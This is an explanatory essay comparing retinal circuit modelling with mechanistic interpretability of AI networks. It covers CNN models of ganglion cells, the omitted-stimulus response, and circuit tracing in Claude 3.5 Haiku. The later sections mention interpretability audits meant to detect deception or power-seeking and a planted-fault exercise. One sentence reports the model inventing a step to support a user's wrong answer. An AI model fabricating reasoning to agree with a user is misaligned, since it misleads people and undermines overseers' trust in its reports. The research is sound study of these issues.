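A model that receives only the image cannot predict how a cell's response varies between repeats. Researchers therefore often judge a model by the explainable variance, the part that comes from differences between images:

explainable variance = total variance − variance between repeats of the same image

share explained = 1 − (average squared error − variance between repeats) / explainable variance

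The squared error here measures how far the model's predictions are from the responses in single runs. In an invented example, a cell responds to four images, and its responses to each image vary between runs with a variance of 5.

| Image | Average number of spikes | Model's prediction | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 1 |

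The four averages have a variance of 5, so half of the total variance of 10 is explainable. The model's average squared error on single runs is 6, with 1 from its error in predicting the averages and 5 from variation between runs. It therefore explains 1 − 6/10 = 40% of the total variance but 1 − (6 − 5)/5 = 80% of the explainable variance. The model still predicts the same response to images A and B, although the cell fires twice as much for B.

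Many studies report the correlation between predicted and measured responses instead of the fraction of variance explained. Correlation ignores errors of scale, so a model that predicts every rise and fall at half its true size correlates perfectly with the average response but explains only 75% of its variance.

Baccus had a more basic objection to such scores. A model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes might score only slightly lower for it. Suppose one image in 1,000 evokes 10 spikes more than average and the model predicts an average response to it. This adds 10²/1,000 = 0.1 to the average squared error, which is 2% of an explainable variance of 5. How much the mistake matters depends on what the brain does with those 10 spikes.

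### From one filter to three layers

Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) tested how well the linear-nonlinear model predicts responses to natural images by flashing photographs onto isolated mouse retinas for a fifth of a second each (*Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*). The model's accuracy varied strongly from one ganglion cell to another.

Subunit models, which can reproduce parasol cells' sensitivity to fine texture, apply a threshold before the ganglion cell adds up its inputs:

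rate = *g*(*w*₁*h*(*k*₁·*s*) + *w*₂*h*(*k*₂·*s*) + …)

Each *k* is the filter of one subunit, *h* is its threshold, and *w* is the strength of its connection.

The extra stage also lets the features a cell responds to change with the image. In a linear-nonlinear model, a small change to the image alters the rate in proportion to *k*·(change). If *g* never falls, extra light at a given point cannot raise the rate for one photograph and lower it for another. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* tested real cells by adding small perturbations to photographs. The cells' sensitivity to the perturbations depended on the photograph, and a convolutional network fitted to other, unperturbed photographs predicted this dependence.

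A convolutional network repeats the same few filters at every position, much as bipolar cells of one type cover the retina. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues fitted such networks to the responses of salamander ganglion cells. They started with three layers because retinal signals pass through strong thresholds at three places: the endings of bipolar cells, the endings of amacrine cells and the point where ganglion cells generate spikes.

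The retinas were shown about an hour of photographs that jittered as they would during steady gaze and jumped to a new view every second. Each network received the last 400 milliseconds of this stimulus as a patch of 50 by 50 squares. Its first two layers each had eight types of unit, repeated across the patch, and its last layer had one unit for each recorded ganglion cell. Training adjusted the connections until the output matched the recorded firing rates as closely as possible.

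On images not used in fitting, the networks predicted the cells' average firing far better than linear-nonlinear models did. Their accuracy approached the limit set by the cells' own variability, although that limit would rise with more repeats than the 5 to 10 available. Adding a fourth layer did not help. The results cover 26 cells, including 17 fast OFF cells and only one ON cell. The networks are also not compact, since Baccus's group calculated that predicting one second of a single cell's firing takes about 20 billion arithmetic operations.

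Models have more room for improvement on other recordings. The free software package openretina lets researchers fit and score models in the same way on public recordings from mice, salamanders and marmosets. In a 2026 benchmark across five datasets, convolutional networks fitted to films explained between 45% and 71% of the explainable variance. The benchmark left out cells whose responses were mostly noise. The datasets differed in species, stimuli, recording methods and numbers of repeats, so the benchmark cannot show why some scores were lower than others. But on this measure, Meister's 80% looks optimistic for films in general, and Chichilnisky's caution looks justified.

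### Responses outside the training images

Predicting responses to new photographs of the same kind is a fairly easy test for the networks. A harder test uses stimuli that look nothing like the images used to fit them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried the artificial stimuli that physiologists had used to discover eight nonlinear effects in real retinas.

Networks fitted to the jittered photographs reproduced seven of the eight effects. For example, their output units responded sooner to stronger flashes, anticipated the position of a steadily moving bar, and fired together after a fixed delay when a moving bar suddenly reversed. The photographs had contained no separately moving objects and no regular flashes, so these results are better evidence than a high score would be that the networks captured something general about the cells' input-output rules.

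The networks fitted to retinal responses to photographs failed to reproduce one effect, the response to an object that moves differently from its background. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the photographs had never triggered this computation, so they fitted new networks to retinal responses to films of swimming fish. The new networks reproduced the effect.

Networks of the same design fitted only to random flicker did much worse on some tests. Their response times depended much less on the strength of a flash, and they did not respond to a missing flash in a regular sequence. Natural scenes drove the units in several combinations, while flicker mainly drove one. Fitting a network cannot reveal parts of the retina's response rule that the stimuli do not engage.

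This warning also applies to the networks fitted to natural scenes. Their memory spans only 400 milliseconds, so they cannot capture slower adaptation. In 2020, Baccus said the group had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim light. It had also not yet checked whether the networks reproduced correlations between cells.

### Units that resemble interneurons

If the networks have the same internal organisation as the retina, they might explain its mechanism as well as predict its output. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for a resemblance using voltage recordings from 43 interneurons in other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They gave the networks the same flicker and searched the 16 types of internal unit, at every position, for the best match to each recorded cell.

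The best model units matched recorded interneurons about as closely as the interneurons matched one another, even though the networks had been fitted using only images and the firing of ganglion cells. Networks that started from different random connections also ended up with very similar units. The units that best matched real interneurons tended to recur in networks fitted to different retinas.

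Picking the best of many candidates makes a match look closer than it would otherwise. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell. A unit in their networks can excite some targets and inhibit others, which most retinal interneurons do not. All signals in the networks also pass through the middle layer, whereas bipolar cells in the retina contact ganglion cells directly.

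The comparison also covers only how the units respond, but a mechanism depends on how they affect the ganglion cells too. Two interneurons with identical voltages could have opposite effects if one released glutamate and the other an inhibitory transmitter.

### A burst after the last flash

One effect that the networks reproduced, the omitted-stimulus response, is a good test of whether they can explain a mechanism, because nobody had a satisfactory account of it. The response is a burst that some ganglion cells fire when a regular sequence of flashes stops. Greg Schwartz and colleagues reported it in salamanders and mice in 2007. The burst's delay increases linearly with the time between flashes, as *Measurement of Anticipative Power of a Retina by Predictive Information* (2016) recounts.

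The timing is the hard part to explain. For example, one hypothetical cell might always fire 200 milliseconds after the last flash, while another might fire after a delay that increases with the time between flashes.

| Time between flashes | Fixed delay: time after last flash | Fixed delay: time after missing flash | Shifting delay: time after last flash | Shifting delay: time after missing flash |
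|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 120 | 180 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 160 | 200 | 40 | 260 | 100 |

The cell with the fixed delay marks only the end of the sequence. The other cell always fires 100 milliseconds after the next flash was due. Plotting its delay after the last flash against the time between flashes gives a line with a slope of 1, compared with 0 for the cell with the fixed delay.

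Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) discuss two earlier explanations in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*. In one, bipolar cells oscillate and adjust their rhythm to the flashes, but recordings from bipolar cells showed no such adjustment. In the other, ON and OFF pathways combine to produce a rebound after the last flash. That model produces a burst, but only its start shifts with the flash rate, while in real cells the peak shifts too.

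### Extracting a circuit from the network

Tanaka and colleagues worried that a network which predicts the spikes might replace one inscrutable system with another. They therefore looked for the smallest part of a fitted network that could still produce the burst, starting with a measure of how much each unit contributes to the output:

contribution = unit's signal × average sensitivity of the output to that signal

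The average covers images ranging from plain grey to the actual image at full contrast. Suppose a ganglion cell's rate is its excitation minus its inhibition minus a threshold of 1, and the actual image produces an excitation of 4 and an inhibition of 1. The rate is then 2. The cell stays silent for the first third of the rise in contrast, so each input affects the rate over only the remaining two thirds. The excitation contributes 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 and the inhibition −1 × 2/3 = −0.67, which add up to 2. A calculation based only on the sensitivity at full contrast would give 4 − 1 = 3.

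The first layer has 10,368 units, but a flash that fills the field gives every unit of the same type the same signal, so Tanaka and colleagues could add up the contributions within each of the eight types. Three types were enough to reproduce the response. One OFF type produced the small responses to individual flashes, and two ON types produced the burst.

One of the two ON types responds early and has a long memory, so it adds up several flashes when they come close together. The other peaks later and has a short memory, so it responds only to the last flash. Rapid flashes strengthen the early signal and make the burst peak earlier. With slower flashes, the late signal dominates.

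Four years later, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, gave a different account of a network of the same design. They again needed three types, but these were two OFF types and one ON type whose response reverses over time. Some of the difference may come from labeling, since Tanaka and colleagues classified units by their eventual effect on the ganglion cell, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues classified them by their own responses. But the explanation of why stronger flashes evoke faster responses also changed. In the 2019 version, slow inhibition from the ON pathway cut short excitation from the OFF pathway. The 2023 version has excitation and inhibition in both pathways, which agrees better with an experiment where the effect persisted after the ON pathway was blocked.

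In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from single types of unit to groups that act together. Their method, CODEC, calculates each unit's contribution to the output at many moments. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few components at a time, to find recurring combinations of contributions. They analyse contributions rather than activity because a very active unit can have no effect on the output, or can reduce it.

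In the networks fitted to salamander cells, one combination of units could give several ganglion cells a similar sensitivity to the image. When several combinations acted at once, a cell's receptive field changed from moment to moment, sometimes from a centre and surround to a slanted or textured pattern. CODEC identifies causes inside the network, which are also causes in the retina only if the network and the retina work alike. Melander and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to be tested in experiments on the interneurons.

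### Blocking inhibition

Ebert, Buffet and colleagues later tested the account of the omitted-stimulus response that Tanaka and colleagues had extracted. In *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* (2024), they showed mouse retinas sequences of 12 dark flashes at five rates. Of 143 ON cells that fired after a sequence ended, 40 shifted their timing in the way that defines the response.

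In 12 cells compared before and after strychnine blocked one kind of inhibition, the burst survived but the slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07. The cells still signalled that the sequence had ended, but no longer signalled when the missing flash had been due. An earlier study had found that blocking inhibition made no difference, but it had checked only whether the burst occurred, not whether its timing shifted.

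Ebert and colleagues explain the shift by a synapse that tires. Dark flashes excite an OFF amacrine cell, whose inhibition delays the ganglion cell's burst. Each flash also uses up some of the synapse's transmitter:

supply left = refill rate / (refill rate + rate of use)

If transmitter refills at a rate of 10 per second, and slow flashes use it at a rate of 1 per second and fast ones at 4, the supply settles at 91% of its maximum during slow flashes and 71% during fast ones. Inhibition is therefore weaker after fast flashes, and the burst comes sooner. In the full model, the synapse loses about 10% of its strength at the slowest flash rate and 30% at the fastest.

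The supply takes several flashes to settle, so the model predicted a lower slope after five flashes than after 12. In new recordings, the slope was 0.69 after five flashes and 0.84 after 12, a smaller difference than the model predicted.

These results are evidence against a shift produced only by ON excitation, at least in mice. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the ON units in Tanaka and colleagues' network represent a mixture of bipolar and amacrine cells. They may be right, but then the network predicted the response without showing which cells produce it.

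The tiring synapse explanation is also uncertain. Strychnine acts on the whole retina, and no method can stop a synapse from tiring without also changing its strength. Ebert and colleagues set several of the model's 19 parameters by hand. They also built a simpler model in which bipolar cell endings tire, and it shifted the burst too, but they rejected it because it could not readily explain the effect of strychnine.

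### Equal predictions from different circuits

The work on direction selectivity showed that different mechanisms can produce the same spikes, and two models can even agree for every possible image. Suppose a ganglion cell fires in proportion to the size of any change in light, whether brighter or darker. Circuit A does this by adding the outputs of an ON unit and an OFF unit. Circuit B does the same with an ON unit twice as strong and an inhibitory cell whose output rises and falls with the light, so darkness excites the ganglion cell by reducing its inhibition.

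| Contrast | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit B with inhibition blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 |

More recordings of the ganglion cell could not distinguish these circuits, whatever the stimulus. A drug that blocks inhibition would distinguish them, because circuit A has no inhibition and would be unaffected. Finding an ON bipolar cell that matches the ON unit would support both circuits equally.

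Real models rarely agree this exactly, so new stimuli can often rule some of them out, as the fish films did. Recordings from interneurons can also reveal wrong assumptions that the spikes do not. The salamander networks, for instance, treat everything before the first threshold as linear. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* compared the responses of primate horizontal cells to a natural film and a film of plain discs, matched so that a cell that adds up light linearly would respond almost identically to both. The responses differed substantially. A network could compensate for such an early nonlinearity in its later layers and still predict the spikes, but its layers would then no longer correspond to stages of the retina.

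The omitted-stimulus response has also appeared in a network with a very different design. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer of interconnected spiking units on natural films. The units had to carry the information needed to predict the film about an eighth of a second ahead, and the training penalised connections that would use a lot of energy. They did not fit the connections to retinal recordings.

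Many of the trained units resembled parasol and midget cells. They anticipated motion, responded to omitted flashes, and predicted the responses of real ganglion cells in several species. An otherwise identical network trained to represent the present frame did not respond to omitted flashes and predicted the real cells' responses less accurately. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the retina is fundamentally organised to give the brain foresight.

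This is a claim about role, and the comparison favours prediction over one version of efficient coding. But Taylor and colleagues chose how far ahead the network should predict partly because that interval matched the recordings well. The timing of the omitted-stimulus response also matches the missing flash only for some regular sequences. When Ebert and colleagues made each flash last half the time between flash onsets, the sequence was just as regular and the cells still fired a burst at the end, but the burst's timing no longer shifted to match the missing flash.

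## The case that full access to an artificial network removes the retina's obstacles

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function, much as the linear-nonlinear model does for a ganglion cell:

activation = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

The activation then becomes an input to units in later layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody designs the steps the network uses to do the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what networks can do and what researchers know about how they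 do it, and warn that the gap may widen as networks grow.

Unlike a retina, an artificial network is a file on a computer, so anyone who has the file can read every weight and activation. Optimists argue that this removes most of what has held neuroscience back.

### Olah's six advantages

Chris Olah was one of the first to try to take an artificial network apart systematically. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he disclaimed any real knowledge of neuroscience but listed six ways an artificial network is easier to study than a brain, and urged researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". The essay does not discuss the retina, but most of the retinal disputes would have gone faster with at least one of these advantages.

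The first advantage of full access is that researchers can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions of natural images, and can return to the same units later. Recording adds no noise, and the units' responses don't weaken with use. With this kind of access, Marre and colleagues could have kept testing the 8% of salamander cells that random flicker failed to map, and could have recorded the bipolar signals that might explain them. Researchers would probably have found the direction-selective cells of primates as soon as they tried slow, steady motion. Much of the argument about noise correlation would not have arisen, because a network given the same input twice normally produces the same activations.

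Researchers also have an artificial network's weights. Olah points out that even a complete map of which neurons connect to which leaves out whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Barlow and Levick had to guess in 1965 where the inhibition acts in a direction-selective circuit, and later physiologists needed pipettes, calcium imaging and electron microscopes to find out. In an artificial network, researchers can look up which unit each negative weight leads to. Weights can also help explain why a unit responds as it does. In Amodei's example, a unit in a vision network responds to cars partly because it receives input from units that respond to wheels in the lower part of the image.

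Third, many networks repeat their units. A convolutional network applies copies of one unit, with identical weights, at every position in the image. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. One person can study 1,000 units. The retina repeats its cells too, but researchers have to work out which cells are copies and whether one group is really several types. They wouldn't have to do this for a convolutional network, because its designer decides which units are copies.

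The fourth advantage, which is relevant to the dispute over names like "bug perceiver", is that researchers can start with random noise and change it step by step to excite a chosen unit more. Features appear in the final image because they raised the unit's activation, whereas a photograph that excites the unit also contains many irrelevant ones. For the toy ganglion cell with weights (−0.25, 1, −0.25), each step brightens the middle square and darkens the other two. If contrasts can run from −1 to 1, the search ends at (−1, 1, −1), a bright spot with dark flanks.

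The method also works for the toy cell that fires in proportion to *s*², whose spike-triggered average was zero. A search that starts at a contrast of 0.1 climbs to 1, and one that starts at −0.1 goes to −1, so two runs are enough to show that the cell responds to both light and dark. An optimised image does not show how often a unit responds to other things, a weakness it shares with labels based on a cell's favourite stimulus. To measure that, researchers need the first advantage, a record of the unit's activity over many ordinary inputs.

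Neuroscientists have applied the technique to real neurons by fitting a network to a neuron and optimising images for the network. Olah doubts that this is as conclusive, because an image may contain details that excite the network but have no effect on the neuron.

The fifth advantage is that researchers can intervene exactly. Two attempts to destroy starburst cells gave opposite results, perhaps because one left more of the cells alive. In an artificial network, a researcher can set a chosen group of units to zero and know that none was missed. Changing a single connection is just as easy, which avoids the problem Ebert and colleagues had with strychnine, which acts on the whole retina.

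Some of Olah's examples go further than silencing. In 2020 Hilton and colleagues removed features from a game-playing network so that it no longer responded to one type of enemy but kept its other abilities. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of a vision network from scratch and spliced it into the original. That is a demanding test, because a wrong account of the piece would probably damage the network's performance.

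The last advantage is that researchers can all study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they can build on each other's studies of neighbouring units. Retina researchers disagreed about joint firing partly because they worked on different species, and a recorded ganglion cell is lost within hours. But companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so outsiders must usually work on smaller, public ones.

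Several disputes about the retina don't involve any obstacle on the list. Whether the redundancy of parasol cells is wasteful depends on which objective a theorist thinks the retina should serve. A simulation, not a new recording, weakened the claim that the retina sits at a critical point. Meister and Chichilnisky disagreed about how well the retina is understood largely because they set different standards for understanding it.

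Olah left out another advantage of artificial networks: people write down the training objective. Researchers do not have to infer from a language model's activations that it was trained to predict text. The objective does not specify what any particular unit contributes, but researchers can investigate that using the rest of the network. Retina researchers mostly lacked access to the brain areas that receive the retina's spikes.

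### A forecast and an appeal

Amodei, who had helped to record nearly every ganglion cell in a patch of salamander retina, gave a timeline for the optimists' hopes in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The aim is a check-up for AI, something like an MRI scan, that would very probably reveal a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching it within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic's goal for 2027 as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei saw the work as urgent because extremely capable AI systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could inspect them properly.

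Part of the evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams searched for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei also described how much work remained. Most single neurons in a language model respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Recording every neuron was therefore not enough, and researchers also had to find combinations of neurons that stood for one concept, which they call features. They had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3%.

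Olah made this case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the details here come from an attendee's blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the post, Olah told the audience that they had "two to three years" to influence the impact of AI. Olah argued that neuroscientists could help because language models also have neurons and are easier to study than brains, so researchers who can't figure out a language model probably can't figure out a brain either.

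The attendee accepted both arguments but thought they did not suit the audience. Most people who wanted to study intelligent systems in general had already left for AI research, and those who remained wanted to understand animals and brains. Audience members applauded a hostile question from the floor.

By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to help check its models. In May, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had set a target of 1 October for assessing the models' behaviour partly through interpretability findings, with methods validated on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests, included interpretability evidence. It had done less testing with misaligned models than it intended, and it retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals work best for alignment.

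The goals that remained on the roadmap do not include Amodei's target for 2027. That deadline has not passed, but using the tools regularly in system cards is a weaker achievement than detecting problems reliably. Knowing whether the tools catch most problems would require knowing how many they miss. Anthropic's interpretability team describes a shift from mapping mechanisms to applying its methods to real models, including a technique that translates a model's activations into readable text.

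### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", which it might reach in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The answer alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, just as a ganglion cell's spikes could not distinguish the circuits that Barlow and Levick considered.

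The researchers could not simply read the explanation from the weights, because of superposition. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It begins with a second network, trained to reproduce the output of certain layers of the original from features that are mostly inactive at any one time:

training penalty = error in reproducing the layers' output + *λ* × penalty for active features

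A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active, which makes them easier to interpret but usually makes the copy less accurate. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. People labelled the relevant features by looking at the texts that activated them, then grouped features with related meanings.

For one particular sentence, the researchers corrected the copy's remaining errors by adding them back as unexplained terms. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each word's position takes from earlier positions. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original for that sentence, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

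effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × weight from A to B

Adding up these effects gives the total input to feature B. Here is an invented example for a feature that promotes the answer "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas", directly | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

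If the feature needs an input above 1, it is active. Setting "Texas" to zero would leave an input of 1.5, so the other two sources would keep the feature active. Reversing the sign of "Texas" would make the input −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 0, which would switch the feature off.

A full diagram of such effects can contain millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues discard the weak ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. In the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features for saying the name of a capital, and both routes led to "Austin". Direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" existed alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

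These results came from the copy, which might work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, using feature labels and groups they had fixed beforehand. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

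They then replaced one intermediate step with another. The same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" activates features for California. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original sentence and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to the answer, this swap should have made no difference. Some swaps with places that were not US states also changed the answer, but they required a stronger intervention.

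In the closest retinal experiment, Huang and colleagues injected ganglion cells with artificial currents copied from recordings of other cells. Lindsey and colleagues instead took the replacement signal from the network they were testing, and could inspect its effect at every later stage.

Some of the agreement between the diagram and the experiment doesn't count as evidence. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some changes in features before that layer are bound to match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

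In a second example, the proposed mechanism passed most of its tests but not all. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but the researchers did not fully understand the one for the last digit.

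### How often tracing succeeds

The Dallas example is one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In another case study, they found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line ending in that word, but only in about half of the poems they investigated. Either the model does not always plan its rhymes, or the 30 million features do not include all the ones it uses to plan them.

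The copy also reproduces the original imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the uncorrected copy of a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next word as the original. The best version matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

A larger gap is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so it traces what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a hard calculation, Lindsey and colleagues could see that the model worked backwards from the suggestion to a made-up step that supported it, but not why the model had attended to the suggestion.

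Other groups have reproduced many of the findings on small public models. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, describe this work in a joint account introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The researchers report that the unexplained terms are often so numerous that they block the important paths. Each diagram also covers a single prompt, so it can explain how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds two numbers in general.

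Studies in this field rarely report success rates like "a quarter". Barez and colleagues complain that many present selected examples without reporting failures or coverage. They estimate that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance. Meister's estimate for the retina was about 80%, but it applied to models that predict a cell's firing and need not reproduce its mechanism. A circuit with the same score would explain more, because it also identifies the parts that produce the behaviour.

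These numbers are low for a method that starts with access to every weight and activation. But the optimists' claim is also about the pace of progress. Neuroscientists took 37 years to get from Barlow and Levick's proposal of a veto to finding direction signals inside starburst branches. According to Amodei, nobody could trace a language model's steps in this way a year before his 2025 essay.

### How closely the retina resembles a network

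The optimists can also argue that the retina's history is a poor guide to artificial networks, because even "complete" recordings captured so little of the circuit.

| | Complete retinal recording | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Output units | Nearly all, in one patch | All |
| Earlier layers | Almost nothing | All |
| Strengths of connections | None | All |
| Later stages that use the output | None | All |
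| Inputs tested | A few hours of images | As many as computing time allows |

Interpretability researchers in the same position would have the activations of one layer, with no weights and no access to the layers before or after it, so it would not be surprising if they disagreed about the layer's function.

The work on direction selectivity fits this argument well. Researchers studied more than the retina's output, and each new kind of access, from pipette recordings to electron microscopy, settled some question. The remaining disputes concern quantities that are still hard to measure, such as how much transmitter each bipolar ending releases. An optimist would expect these disputes to end quickly if researchers could read those quantities from a file.

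The comparison also depends on whether networks are organised like retinas. In *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy* (2024), Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues compared mouse retina, mouse visual cortex and artificial networks. They recorded 1,149 ganglion cells from isolated retinas and 640 neurons from the primary visual cortex of living mice, showing both the same moving stripes and drifting patterns of dots and short lines. From the responses, they built a kind of map in which each point is a neuron, and neurons that respond to the same patterns with similar timing lie close together.

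The ganglion cells formed separate clusters, and the receptive fields of cells within a cluster formed the regular mosaics that mark a cell type. Cortical neurons spread almost evenly across their map, with one kind of response blending into the next. Dyballa and colleagues then showed the patterns to ResNet50 and VGG16, two convolutional networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The networks' units formed tighter clusters than the ganglion cells did, and the researchers concluded that these networks are "more like big retinas than little brains". Two networks that other groups had proposed as models of the mouse's visual system also resembled the retina more than the cortex.

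Some of this clustering follows from the design of convolutional networks. Most clusters consisted of copies of one unit at different positions, which necessarily respond alike to a pattern that repeats across the whole image. But copying does not explain why so few units fell between the clusters. Dyballa and colleagues attribute this to the different sets of copies having largely unrelated activity. They acknowledge that a wider range of stimuli might change the maps, but expect the main contrast to hold.

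The retina is therefore a reasonable comparison for vision networks, where Olah's third advantage is strongest. The comparison fits language models less well. They also reuse the same weights, at every position in a text, but their neurons typically respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts and do not sort into a few dozen recognisable types. Researchers had to construct 30 million features to study one such model. The retina may therefore be an unusually easy circuit to describe, and a language model a harder one, even though researchers have nearly perfect access to the model and very poor access to the retina.

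An experiment could separate the two factors. Interpretability researchers could try to work out what the units in one layer of a small language model do, using only that layer's activations on a limited set of texts. If they disagreed much as retina researchers have, then agreed once they had the weights and the other layers, poor access would be the likelier cause of the disputes about the retina.

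## The case that some obstacles remain under full access

A pessimist can turn the history of the retina into an argument about artificial networks:

1. Researchers recorded nearly all the output of some patches of retina.
2. They went on disagreeing about what the output cells do.
3. Some of the disagreement had causes other than missing data.
4. Those causes also exist in artificial networks.

If all this is right, some disputes about a network will continue even after researchers have read every activation and weight.

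Optimists point out that the recordings covered only ganglion cells, so nobody has studied a retina with the access that interpretability researchers routinely have. This objection is strong enough that the retina alone cannot show that some obstacles remain under full access.

Better access ended some disagreements, such as the one over the inhibition of direction-selective cells. Others, such as whether the redundancy of parasol cells is wasteful, had little to do with access. So missing data wasn't the only cause of disagreement, but we can't tell from the retina how much would have remained with full access.

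Whether the same causes exist in artificial networks is a separate question that researchers can test directly on networks whose every weight they know. The retina's history is useful mainly as a guide to what to look for.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know which logic gates the network combines and which units compute them. A network could combine gates to compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

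Two accounts can fit the same network even when every number in it is known. An invented example is a network with two hidden units whose output is 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2.

| Inputs A, B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two accounts of the units match every row. In the first, we call unit 1 "on" at 1 or more and unit 2 "on" only at 3. Unit 1 then computes "A or B", unit 2 computes "A and B", and the output is on when unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. In the second, we call unit 1 "on" only at 2 and unit 2 "on" at 1 or more. The units then exchange roles, and the output is on when unit 2 is on and unit 1 is off.

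An intervention can test whether unit 1 computes "A and B" or "A or B". We give the network the inputs 0 and 1, but set unit 1 to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If unit 1 computes "A and B", both units are now on and the output should be off. The output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which is on, as expected if unit 1 computes "A or B".

Méloux and colleagues applied both kinds of test to their XOR network. They found 85 smaller circuits inside it that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that matched its activations. They then tried the stricter test, swapping activations between inputs, on two candidate recipes. Both passed perfectly, and their steps could be assigned to parts of the network in 159 ways in all, so even the stricter test did not single out one explanation.

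The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments that passed the swapping test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such assignment.

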